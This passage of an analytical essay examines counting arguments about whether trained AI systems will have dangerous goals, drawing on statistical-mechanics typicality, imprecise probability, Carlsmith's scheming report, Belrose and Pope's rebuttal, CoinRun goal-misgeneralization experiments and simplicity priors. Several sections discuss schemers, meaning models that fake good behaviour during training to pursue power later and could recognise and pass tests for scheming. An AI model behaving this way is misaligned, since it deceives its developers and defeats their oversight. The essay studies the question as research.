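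Under the same bound, raising the invented figure of 1 in 10<sup>9999</sup> to 50% requires a C of at least 5 × 10<sup>9998</sup>, or about 2<sup>33,215</sup>. That is equivalent to 33,215 yes-or-no answers, or about four kilobytes. Training data contain far more information than this, but nearly all of it concerns other things. Data also can't separate a friendly goal from an unfriendly one if both lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the number of possible goals matters less here than which goals training can distinguish.

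The bound is also much less useful for goals that are curves. Scaling Brownian motion up by 1% gives a distribution with no density relative to the original, so no value of C covers this small change. And if safe goals aren't very rare, a small C is enough to make them common. In the earlier example of Brownian goals for a plot of land, 6.4% of goals were safe, so a C of 16 allows priors that put all their probability on safe goals.

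### Typical states of a gas

Physicists have long argued about a similar step. If we remove a partition that keeps a gas in one half of a box, the gas spreads out and stays spread out. Its exact state, or *microstate*, is the position and momentum of every particle, so for n particles it is a point in a space of 6n dimensions. In nearly all of the available volume of this space, the gas is spread evenly through the box. Some physicists explain the spreading by saying it happens for *typical* starting states, meaning nearly all of them by volume. They don't claim that anybody picked the starting state at random.

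*Typicality and the Role of the Lebesgue Measure in Statistical Mechanics* (Pitowsky, 2012) begins with a finite example. Sinners in hell watch a film whose frames are 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each black or white. Every frame determines the next, and the film shows all 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible pictures before it repeats. Almost all of these look grey, because in over 99.9999% of them between 49.75% and 50.25% of the pixels are white. Counting the pictures is enough to explain why the film is dull in the long run, without using probability. But a viewer can't use the count to predict the next two minutes, because the film could open with 50,000 years of masterpieces.

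The possible states of a gas form a continuum, so we can't count them. Pitowsky argues that *Lebesgue measure*, the standard notion of length and volume, is the only proper extension of counting. For sequences of zeros and ones of a fixed finite length, the measure of a set is the fraction of all such sequences that it contains. We can extend this to infinite sequences by requiring that the measures of countably many non-overlapping sets add up to the measure of their union. If we then read each sequence as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, we get ordinary length. But Pitowsky calls the resulting explanation of how gases behave weak, because without further knowledge we can't use it to predict anything about a particular stretch of time.

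Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, objects that we could get other measures by matching sequences with numbers in other ways. For example, the *logistic map* moves a point x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). If the starting points are spread uniformly, half of them lie below 1/2, but after one step only 29% do. Researchers who study this map use a measure that the map leaves unchanged, and that measure gives more weight to points near 0 and 1. We can get it from the same infinite sequences by matching them with numbers differently. So the space of states alone doesn't determine the measure, and we also have to look at how the states move.

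Werndl's own justification mainly requires that the system's motion leave the measure unchanged and that the measure fit the ways people could prepare the system. Experimenters lack perfect control, so Werndl assumes that a small shift in a region of states changes its probability only slightly. A set should then count as typical exactly when it has probability 1 under every such preparation. Werndl proves that the standard measures meet these conditions, and that any other measure that meets them gives the same typical sets.

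This is a version of "every reasonable measure" that defines "reasonable" without assuming the answer. Werndl gives a similar argument for sets whose measure is close to 1. It relies on a condition similar to the density bound, namely that any set with a small enough measure under one distribution also has a small measure under the other.

Other critics also emphasize how the system moves. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, distinguishes three explanations that appeal to typicality and rejects two because they ignore this motion. If the particles of a gas never moved, a gas that started in a corner would stay there, however few such states there were. Frigg and Werndl (2012), in *Demystifying Typicality*, add a condition on the motion called *epsilon-ergodicity*. Roughly, apart from a very small set of starting states, the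 gas spends time in each region of states in proportion to the region's measure. They argue that typical gases have this property, so typical starting states lead to equilibrium. Their argument uses two notions of "almost all", a topological one for gases and a measure-based one for starting states, which can disagree in other settings.

Hemmo and Shenker, in *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*, think that typicality can't justify the step from "most" to "probably". Even if nearly all states have some property, we need a further reason to believe that the actual state has it, and they get this reason from experience. Suppose we release many gases from half a box and record how often each result occurs. Many measures fit these frequencies, and we choose a simple one to predict what the next gas will do. If some other measure had fitted the results instead of volume, we could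 have learned nothing about real gases from a theorem about nearly all states by volume.

Wilhelm (2025), in *Typicality First*, keeps typicality rather than replacing it with probability. He interprets the law of large numbers to mean that an event's probability is *typically*, rather than probably, close to its frequency. If this is right, typicality explains why frequencies can guide the probabilities we assign, but a defender of counting would still have to specify which measure determines whether a goal is typical.

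### What plays the part of the motion for AI

In the comparison with AI, the random starting weights and the random order of the training data correspond to the starting state of the gas, the training method to the laws of motion, and the trained system to the gas's end state. Nobody disputes the measure on starting weights, because developers choose it. Anyone who counts goals without considering training makes the mistake Frigg describes, because they measure the possible end states but ignore how the system reaches them.

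Werndl's condition that the motion leaves the measure unchanged doesn't help much here. Suppose each network eventually reaches a state that further training doesn't change. Then training also leaves *every* probability distribution over these final states unchanged, so we can't use the condition to determine whether training is more likely to end at a safe state or a dangerous one.

Roulette shows what training would have to be like for a simple count to work. Suppose a wheel has 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black, and the distance the ball travels has a density with a single peak no higher than 1/4 per turn. Neighbouring pockets then get nearly the same probability, and red comes up between 49.3% and 50.7% of the time for any such density. We can therefore estimate the chance of red by counting pockets, without knowing how the croupier throws. This argument, which goes back to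 Henri Poincaré, works because a slightly harder throw moves the ball from red to black.

For goals, the corresponding claim would be that small changes to the starting weights scatter the results evenly across the possible goals. If most starting weights instead lead to systems with similar goals, we can't infer the probability of a dangerous goal from the share of possible goals that are dangerous. Training could then be reliably safe or reliably dangerous, however many other goals are possible.

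Following Hemmo and Shenker, we could instead train many systems and see how often they turn out badly. If developers train 1,000 small systems from independent random starts and none misbehaves in a test, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such systems would. This replaces the count with evidence about the actual training process, but the evidence covers only systems trained that way and behaviour the test can detect. Nobody can observe how often superintelligent machines take over, so people have to extrapolate from weaker systems, and much of the disagreement is about whether that extrapolation is valid.

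### Should we expect to avoid meagre sets?

With infinitely many outcomes, someone might try to avoid measures altogether and argue that a machine almost certainly won't have a perfect goal because the perfect goals form a meagre set in C[0,1]. In work on learning from evidence, philosophers have debated whether meagreness should influence belief in this way.

Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that it is biased by 1.5, and each tail halves them. Six heads in a row raise the probability of bias from 50% to 92%, and seven tails after that lower it to 8%. Whatever has happened so far, a long enough run of heads will raise the gambler's probability of bias above 90%, and a long enough run of tails will lower it below 10%. The set of sequences on which it swings between these levels forever is therefore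 residual. Yet the gambler is certain that this won't happen, because it has probability 0 whether the coin is fair or biased.

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot argued that results like this count against standard Bayesian theory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) Under quite general conditions, people who follow the theory must be certain that evidence will lead them to the truth, even when it fails to do so on a topologically typical sequence. Belot thinks a modest person should be able to have doubts.

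Jessi Cisewski, Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's topological standard of modesty defeats itself, because it requires an immodest certainty. On a residual set of sequences, the proportion of heads never settles down but keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Someone who gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain, before tossing any coin, that its proportion of heads will behave like this. Adam Elga had already replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that Belot's argument works only against those who require probabilities to add up over countably many separate events.

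The critics' point applies even more strongly to goals. Nobody can give probability 0 both to every meagre set of continuous functions and to every shy one, because how rough a typical graph is depends on which notion is used. If probabilities are countably additive, even one of these conditions is impossible to meet, since every probability measure on C[0,1] is concentrated on a set that is both meagre and shy. So the fact that perfect goals are meagre is no reason to think a machine's goal is imperfect. There are better reasons, such as the difficulty of specifying everything people care about.

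### Using a range of probabilities

We can express our uncertainty with a set of priors instead of a single one. In the theory of *imprecise probability*, we report the lowest and highest probability that any prior in the set gives to an event. The density bound already gives such a range. With ten good outcomes in a million and C equal to 1,000, the probability of a safe goal lies between 0 and 1%. In these terms, "every reasonable measure makes friendly goals rare" means that the upper end of the range is small.

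One LessWrong commenter found this kind of uncertainty hard to understand. Suppose you were offered a bet that wins you a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and loses you one cent if it does, and imagine the bet could be settled either way. The commenter argued that you would surely accept, so you must have a probability in mind. But accepting shows only that you think the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. Someone whose probability of survival ranges from 10% to 90% would accept too, and could still refuse either side of an even-odds bet.

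If the set of priors is too large, we can't learn from experience. Suppose the set includes one prior that gives a machine probability 1 of being safe and another that gives it probability 0. The range is then 0 to 1, and evidence that is possible under both priors won't narrow it. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a smaller set in 1996. With his set, if k out of n observed cases had some property, the probability that the next case has it lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s), where s is a fixed number, usually 1 or 2. With no observations, the range is 0 to 1 for every property. If s is 2 and all 98 observed systems were safe, the probability that the next one is safe lies between 98% and 100%.

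Walley's ranges don't depend on how we group the possibilities, so they avoid the problem that undermines indifference. The range for "safe" stays the same whether we divide the ways of being dangerous into three kinds or three million. But the method assumes that the next system is the same kind of case as the earlier ones, which is what people dispute when it is much more capable.

A range can also leave a decision open. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, while withholding it is worth 0. Release is better if the probability of danger is below about 0.1%. With a range from 0 to 2%, release is better under some priors and worse under others. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest, which means withholding the system, since the expected value of release could be as low as −19. A more permissive rule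 allows any option that is best under at least one prior in the set, so the developer could do either.

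## Counting arguments about trained neural networks

Training discards networks that do badly, so a count relevant to real systems should cover only the goals that would make a model do well in training. The best-known count of this kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour.

The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), makes many small changes to a network's weights, each in the direction that most improves results on a batch of examples. An *episode* is the period over which training rewards results, such as one game. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it does well in training because it expects this to help it or other AIs gain power later, to serve a goal that extends beyond the episode. He assumes the model pursues goals and knows it is in training.

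### The strict argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. What Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument* then has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It could want gold coins during the episode, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with gold coins.
2. A schemer can want almost anything, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time.
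3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming preserves the model's goal. A model that wants paperclips gains little by collecting coins if training will change its goal anyway. Carlsmith imagines somebody who stacks bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting their brain to make them stack better. By the end, they might be obsessed with bricks or prefer different charities.

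As Carlsmith notes, step 3 needs a measure because there are infinitely many possible goals. On a real computer, a network's weights have only finitely many possible settings, so we could count those. But step 2 lists goals, and we don't know how many weight settings correspond to each.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the move from step 3 to step 4, because SGD may favour one class of models over another. He compares this with guessing whether Bob ate Chinese or Mexican food when there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if each cuisine is equally likely.

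A simple model gives the figures in between. Let each restaurant's score be Bob's liking for its cuisine plus its own quality, and let Bob pick the highest score. Liking and quality both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and 1 respectively. With ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican, he eats Chinese food with probability 91% if s is 0, 80% if s is 1 and 64% if s is 3. Even with 2<sup>100</sup> Chinese restaurants, he would choose the Mexican one about a fifth of the time if s were 10, because the best of 2<sup>100</sup> draws from a bell curve is only about 11.5 standard deviations above the mean. A distribution with more extreme values would help the larger group more. So a huge majority of schemers could matter a lot or fairly little, depending on how differently SGD treats the classes.

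Carlsmith similarly argues that if there were 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, but each step of SGD could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to offset that ratio. A large training run may have more than a million steps. However, those steps help only if schemers do slightly worse in training than other models. They may do worse because a schemer has to work out that it should behave well. If a network can do 10,000 steps of computation in sequence and this reasoning takes ten of them, the schemer uses 0.1% of its sequential computation on it. Carlsmith considers such disadvantages a major source of hope.

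### The nearest goal

SGD changes a network a little at a time, so it also matters which goals are close to its current one. Carlsmith considers a model whose goal falls just short of earning the highest reward. Because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be the nearest goal that would earn more. Similarly, if there are ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest is probably Chinese.

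If the restaurants are scattered independently, that probability is 91%. But Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the Chinese restaurants may all be in one neighbourhood. In the extreme case, where they share a single address chosen at random, the probability falls to 1 in 11. Schemer-like goals could be clustered too. To acquire any of them, a model that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about what happens afterwards. If that change is hard for SGD to make, all these goals are far away.

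Early training also tends to leave the model near the intended goal. A model that has learned to collect round gold objects, for example, needs only a small correction to collect gold coins. And SGD will move the model towards scheming only if each small change along the way improves the reward. Carlsmith takes this last objection seriously but doesn't think it rules out scheming.

### The hazy argument

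The version that Carlsmith finds more persuasive has only two steps:

1. A model could become a schemer and still get high reward in many ways, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, unless we have a strong reason to think training won't produce a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously.

Carlsmith calls this the *hazy counting argument* and admits that it is informal and unprincipled. The argument still depends partly on the number of goals. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give this possibility much weight, since it requires one peculiar goal. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals and know they are in training.

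### A parody about addition

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything on them. So there are more overfitting networks, and by this argument we should expect SGD to produce one.

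They give the numbers for a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function can assign any of the 19,999 sums to each pair, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> functions, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of them give the right answer to all 992 problems in the training set.

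A typical function that fits the training set of addition problems gets about one new problem in 20,000 right. Belrose and Pope say that the share of these functions with more than 50% accuracy on new problems is too small for standard software to compute. Using logarithms, we can estimate it at roughly 1 in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. Yet trained networks learn to solve new addition problems.

This refutes the assumption that SGD is equally likely to find any function that fits the data. Under that assumption, we could learn nothing from the 992 examples about the other 99,999,008 problems, because the answers to those problems would be random whatever the examples were. Any method that learns a general rule from examples contradicts this assumption. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, discusses a related mistake about the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all optimisation methods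 do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Real problems aren't a random sample of all possible ones, so some methods work much better than others.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set but less than 53% accurate on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy. The bad networks were often close to the good one in the space of weights, but SGD still didn't reach them.

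But the parody doesn't show that SGD avoids schemers. A successful schemer also answers new addition problems correctly, since a wrong answer could expose it. Carlsmith made this point in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. If SGD avoids overfitting because it favours models with some property, we need to know what that property is and whether schemers lack it. We can't learn this from success on new examples of the same kind, because honest models and schemers both succeed on them.

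### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting arguments about deception himself, replied that one should count the programs or network weights that implement functions, rather than the functions themselves. A simple function can have far more implementations than a complicated one.

Suppose that a program for solving addition problems has 20,000 bits, that an addition rule needs 1,000 of them, and that the computer ignores the rest. The other 19,000 bits can then be anything, so 2<sup>19,000</sup> programs add correctly. A program that memorises the 992 training answers needs about 14,174 bits to store them. That leaves at most 5,826 bits, and so at most 2<sup>5,826</sup> programs for each way of storing the answers, even if we use all the remaining bits to choose what the program does on new problems. Programs that add correctly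 outnumber these by a factor of about 2<sup>13,000</sup>, so counting programs predicts that the network will learn to add.

So Hubinger is right that the parody doesn't refute every count. But to conclude anything about scheming, he would need to know how many settings of a network's weights produce schemers and how many produce other high-scoring models. He agreed that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to know this. His critics also doubted that reasoning about idealised computer programs carries over to neural networks. One participant added that the right measure on weights is the distribution developers use to choose the starting weights. With that measure, we no longer need to assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely, and the participant wouldn't call the result a counting argument.

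Turner makes the same demand in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a memo that draws on an early draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He thinks the strict argument and the parody both count the wrong things. Repairing the argument would require estimating the volume of weight settings that lead to scheming, allowing for the fact that many settings compute the same function. Until someone does this, he says, counting gives roughly zero evidence that scheming will arise. He also considers the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant.

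The memo is narrower than its title suggests. Turner considers models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly using human feedback. He sets aside systems deliberately trained to act independently, and says he is worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Since developers now train many models to carry out long tasks, his argument leaves out much of current practice. Without claiming that alignment is easy, he argues that if scheming is unlikely, developers can learn more from ordinary experiments, because they don't have to assume that a model is hiding its goals.

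### Was overfitting a fair test?

Carlsmith accepts that his hazy argument would once have led people to take overfitting seriously, but doesn't see this as a mistake. Before anyone had tried training large networks, it would have been reasonable to think they might overfit. A well-known 2006 textbook warned about overfitting, using curves that pass through every data point and swing wildly between them.

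Carlsmith returns to Bob to explain why one such guess being wrong needn't change the next. Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We might have guessed that Bob went to the cinema last week, but he played golf. This tells us something about his taste in leisure but very little about his taste in food. Carlsmith would change his mind if we had seen Bob seek out Mexican restaurants in another city full of Chinese ones.

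This is a good defence of taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't give us a probability. If one person thinks "substantial weight" means 5% and another thinks it means 50%, the hazy argument can't settle the disagreement. Belrose and Pope have a similar problem when they conclude that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting a bad argument for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure, so the support for it has to come mostly from their separate claims about which functions SGD favours.

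Another commenter replied that people have already solved overfitting. Early attempts to train networks often went wrong, and researchers developed better techniques. The success of today's networks therefore doesn't show that it was wrong to expect overfitting. Nobody yet has comparable techniques for preventing scheming.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the success comes from those techniques. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers scale the training settings properly. That is hard to explain if good generalisation is fragile. But researchers could also work on overfitting by trial and error, because they could detect it by testing a network on new examples. A schemer might pass a test for scheming, so developers may not know which of their attempts to prevent it failed.

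### If goals only summarise behaviour

The strict argument is based on a count of goals, whereas the parody is based on a count of functions. Belrose and Pope think this difference matters only if goal realism is true, meaning that a model's goal is stored separately from the machinery that pursues it. Replacing "coins" with "paperclips" in the stored goal would then redirect everything the model does, so it seems to make sense to count the goals that could be stored there.

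They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that a goal only summarises a model's many habits. On this view, two supposed goals that lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation are the same goal. Counting goals would therefore mean counting the different ways a model could behave outside its training data. But that is counting functions, the method that failed for addition.

Belrose and Pope offer two main reasons for preferring reductionism. The first is that an engine that could pursue any goal would be less efficient than a specialised network, because it would have to keep information that is useless for the model's actual tasks. The second is that an internal objective may not describe what the whole system does. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. With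 enough plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future operations. The system doesn't scheme, but patients who need surgery still wouldn't get it.

Belrose and Pope also compare goal realists with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's usual surroundings, snapping at either catches the same insects. They reply that evolution only needed to produce frogs that behave the right way in the situations they are likely to meet, and that there is no further fact about what the frog is aiming at.

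This works as long as the situations stay the same. It matters a great deal whether the frog snaps at black pellets flicked past it, and we can ask this without mentioning inner goals. One commenter noted that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman. So reductionism removes the list of goals that the strict argument counts, but it doesn't tell us what a model will do in new situations.

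A summary can also be very useful for predicting behaviour. We could describe a chess program with a huge table of positions and moves, but "it is trying to win" is much shorter and applies to positions that aren't in the table. Carlsmith similarly argues that if he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, his goal is part of the explanation. He thinks models could have goals in this sense, though he expects them to be messier than the picture of a slot and an engine. Belrose and Pope say they never meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. They object mainly to treating the possibilities as equally likely, and use reductionism as a backup argument.

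### Moving the coin

The *CoinRun* agent that ran past the coin provides some evidence on both disputes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) usually trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. At first, the coin was always at the right end of each level.

They then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the learned goal, and doing it in more levels helped further. This is hard to reconcile with a uniform count over functions, because an astronomical number of strange rules would fit those 2,000 levels and fail elsewhere, but the agents mostly learned to go to the coin.

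A few varied examples weren't always enough. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region near that corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. In a third experiment, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

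It is also hard to say what the *CoinRun* agent's goal was. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. A goal realist would have to decide which part held the goal, while a reductionist can say that the agent ran right without settling that question.

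These failures happened because two simple rules gave nearly the same results in training. Developers could separate the rules by adding levels where the results differed. This remedy may not work for a schemer, which can recognise such tests and give the answer the developers want.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training objective that gives more weight to rare failures. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right misses it in those levels but still gets 99% of the best possible average reward, so training that stops within 2% of the best average could produce this agent. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets. The agent that always runs right has low average regret across this mix of levels, but very high regret in the levels with a moved coin. The paper proves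 that approximately maximising average reward can produce the wrong goal, while minimising expected regret for the worst mix of levels rules this out in its model. In experiments in simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary random variation of the levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The guarantee covers only the levels in the model, and developers can't include a real opportunity to take over the world among their training levels.

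### Exchanges in 2025 and 2026

The debate over the parody continued in late 2025 or after, in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A critic of counting arguments used *CoinRun* to argue that "many goals fit the training data" can't be a good general reason to expect the wrong one. A defender answered that, under any reasonable model of what SGD favours, the unwanted ways of generalising still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The critic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out everything people successfully use networks for. For example, chatbots follow instructions in many languages even when they learned to do so from English examples.

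Steven Byrnes, another participant, tried to defend the counting argument by combining it with simplicity. A program that contains the words "the goal is" and then reads whatever random bits come next in its memory is shorter than one that also spells out "helpfulness". If 40 random bits determine the goal, any particular setting of them has a 1 in 2<sup>40</sup> chance. Byrnes argued that training wouldn't correct such a goal, because a capable model with almost any goal would give the right answers during training in order to pursue its goal later.

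This example assumes that the model has a separate goal slot, that SGD leaves the random bits unchanged while it adjusts everything else, and that the model can already scheme. Byrnes accepts the last point and agrees that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to rule out scheming. The *CoinRun* agents were nowhere near capable of scheming. So the count can't show by itself that models will scheme. At most, it suggests that a scheming model's goal could be almost anything.

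*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares a list of goals to a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map because flattening the globe distorts areas. Describing a complicated mind by its goal may distort probabilities in a similar way. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the post still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers train systems.

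A commenter responded by counting weight settings instead. Of all the possible settings for a network with a quadrillion layers, some would give a superintelligence, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small share of these to be friendly. The author found this a more reasonable starting point. But developers don't find capable networks by trying random settings, and the few capable networks in a random sample needn't resemble the ones that SGD finds using human data.

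Gyges makes this point against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comparing its reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Evolution can make new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins for red and green colour vision, for example, are about 96% similar, so one is easy to reach from the other. Developers likewise start from human data and existing systems, and can study each system before building the next. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but doesn't accept that disaster is nearly certain.

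This is a strong objection to anyone who treats a future AI as a random draw from all possible minds. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument about the nearest goal, which concerns the goals SGD could reach by making small changes to a partly trained model. Whether similarity between neighbouring systems helps or hurts developers depends on whether the nearest high-scoring goal is the one they intended or a schemer's.

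## Priors from program length and from training

Counting goals requires a measure, and two candidates look less arbitrary than the rest. One gives more probability to goals that short computer programs can compute. The other weights each kind of system by how often a given training method produces it.

### Writing a goal by tossing coins

Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, and stop as soon as the program is complete. A particular program of n bits then comes up with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so a particular 10-bit program is 1,024 times as likely as a particular 20-bit one. Some programs compute no goal, so we leave those out and scale up the other probabilities to sum to 1. The *simplicity prior* gives each goal the total probability of the programs that compute it. The Alignment Forum's entry on random utility functions uses a prior of this kind.

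The length of the shortest program for a goal is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. A goal with complexity n has probability at least 1/2<sup>n</sup>, so every computable goal has a positive probability. If "almost all" means "all except a set of probability zero", the claim that almost all goals are dangerous is therefore false if even one computable goal is safe. A true claim about this prior would have to give a number for the probability that a goal is dangerous.

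The number depends on the programming language, because a goal that takes ten bits in one language may take a thousand in another. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found that this difference is limited for universal languages, which can run an interpreter for any other language. The result is now called the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant c such that every goal's shortest program in A is at most c bits longer than its shortest program in B. To prove this, we write an interpreter for B in language A and let c be its length. If we put the interpreter in front of any B program, we get an A program that does the same thing.

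So if the interpreter takes 100 bits, a goal's probability in A is at least 2<sup>-100</sup> (about 10<sup>-30</sup>) times its probability in B, ignoring the rescaling. The theorem therefore allows a goal to be more likely than not in one language and to have a probability of about 10<sup>-30</sup> in the other.

A constant like this hardly matters when we predict a long sequence of events. Solomonoff showed that if some computable rule gives the true probabilities of a sequence of yes-or-no events, the prior's expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the number of bits in that rule's shortest program. An extra 100 bits raises that limit by about 35 over an endless sequence, so later predictions are nearly unaffected. But we have no such sequence for a machine's goal. We want the probability of one event before we see it, which is when the choice of language matters most.

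### A language for any goal

We can make any computable goal likely by designing a language for it. Starting from an ordinary universal language, we define a new one in which the one-bit program 0 computes the chosen goal, and any program that starts with 1 does whatever the rest of it would do in the ordinary language. The new language is universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer in it, but the chosen goal has a probability of at least 1/2.

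If we reserve the ten programs 0, 10, 110 and so on for a chosen goal, and start every ordinary program with ten 1s, the goal's probability rises to at least 99.9%. That goal could be making paperclips or, if it is computable, the human value function. So the simplicity prior doesn't determine whether most goals are dangerous until we specify a language. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because an interpreter for the new language has to contain the chosen goal, so it can be very long if the goal is complicated.

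We can't exclude such a language just by requiring a simple one, because how simple a language is depends on the language we describe it in. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by letting universal computers emulate one another at random, hoping that unnatural ones would rarely come up in the long run. He proved that no stationary distribution over all the computers exists, so the method can't single out the natural ones. The prior that Cross and colleagues suggest for their proxies, which favours simple functions, also requires choosing a language if simplicity means program length.

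A better reply uses the density bound from the discussion of typicality. Suppose that interpreters between the languages people use are never longer than 10,000 bits, and that all safe goals together have a probability of 1/2<sup>1,000,000</sup> in one of these languages. Then their total probability is at most about 1/2<sup>990,000</sup> in each of the others. The rigged language isn't a counterexample, because its interpreter would be far longer than 10,000 bits. The argument still needs evidence that a safe goal takes about a million bits to specify.

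### Pointing instead of spelling out

The usual evidence is that human values are complicated. Yudkowsky gives examples of minds that have all our values except boredom, or all except a concern for what is real. These examples suggest that a goal has to include a great many details to be safe. If each detail takes some bits to write down, the total could be large.

A program can avoid spelling these details out, though. "Bring me everything on this shopping list" is a short instruction however long the list is. Similarly, if a description of an outcome includes the people in it, a program could find a person in the description and work out what that person wants. Picking out one of eight billion people takes 33 bits. Nobody knows how many bits a method for reading wishes from a brain would take, but its length needn't grow with the number of things people care about.

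The pointer could be much shorter in a language model, which has already learned a lot about what people want by predicting their writing. Suppose the model has a million internal concepts and its goal is to promote one of them. Specifying which one takes about 20 bits. If "what people want" is one of the concepts, then *given the model*, that goal takes about as many bits to specify as promoting paperclips. The details of human values still take up space in the model, but it had to learn them anyway.

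I think this defeats the argument that a machine is unlikely to have human values merely because they are complicated. It doesn't show that the machine is likely to have them, since a 20-bit pointer chosen at random would pick the right concept about one time in a million. A model's concept of what people want may also work for the situations people write about and still give a high value to some terrible world that nobody has described. Such worlds are like the thin spikes in Cross and colleagues' model, and a powerful machine would search for them.

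Several concepts are also close to the intended one. A coding assistant could aim at what its user wants, what its developer wants, or whatever earns a high score. These three differ little in description length, so we have to look at a model's training to find out which one it follows.

### The distribution that training defines

Once a developer has fixed the data, the network's architecture and the optimiser's settings, only the random seed can still vary. It determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The probability that training produces a dangerous system is therefore a definite number, even if nobody knows it.

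A single artificial neuron shows how different this distribution can be from a count of functions. Suppose the neuron has seven inputs, each either on or off, and each input has an independent random weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The neuron adds the weights of the inputs that are on, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each combination. If these were all equally likely, the function that is always 0 would have a probability of 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. But the neuron computes that function whenever all seven weights are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 128.

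Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found a similar bias in larger networks in 2018. They drew random weights for networks with seven on-off inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, and recorded the function each network computed. Functions whose outputs compressed well appeared far more often than the rest. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>.

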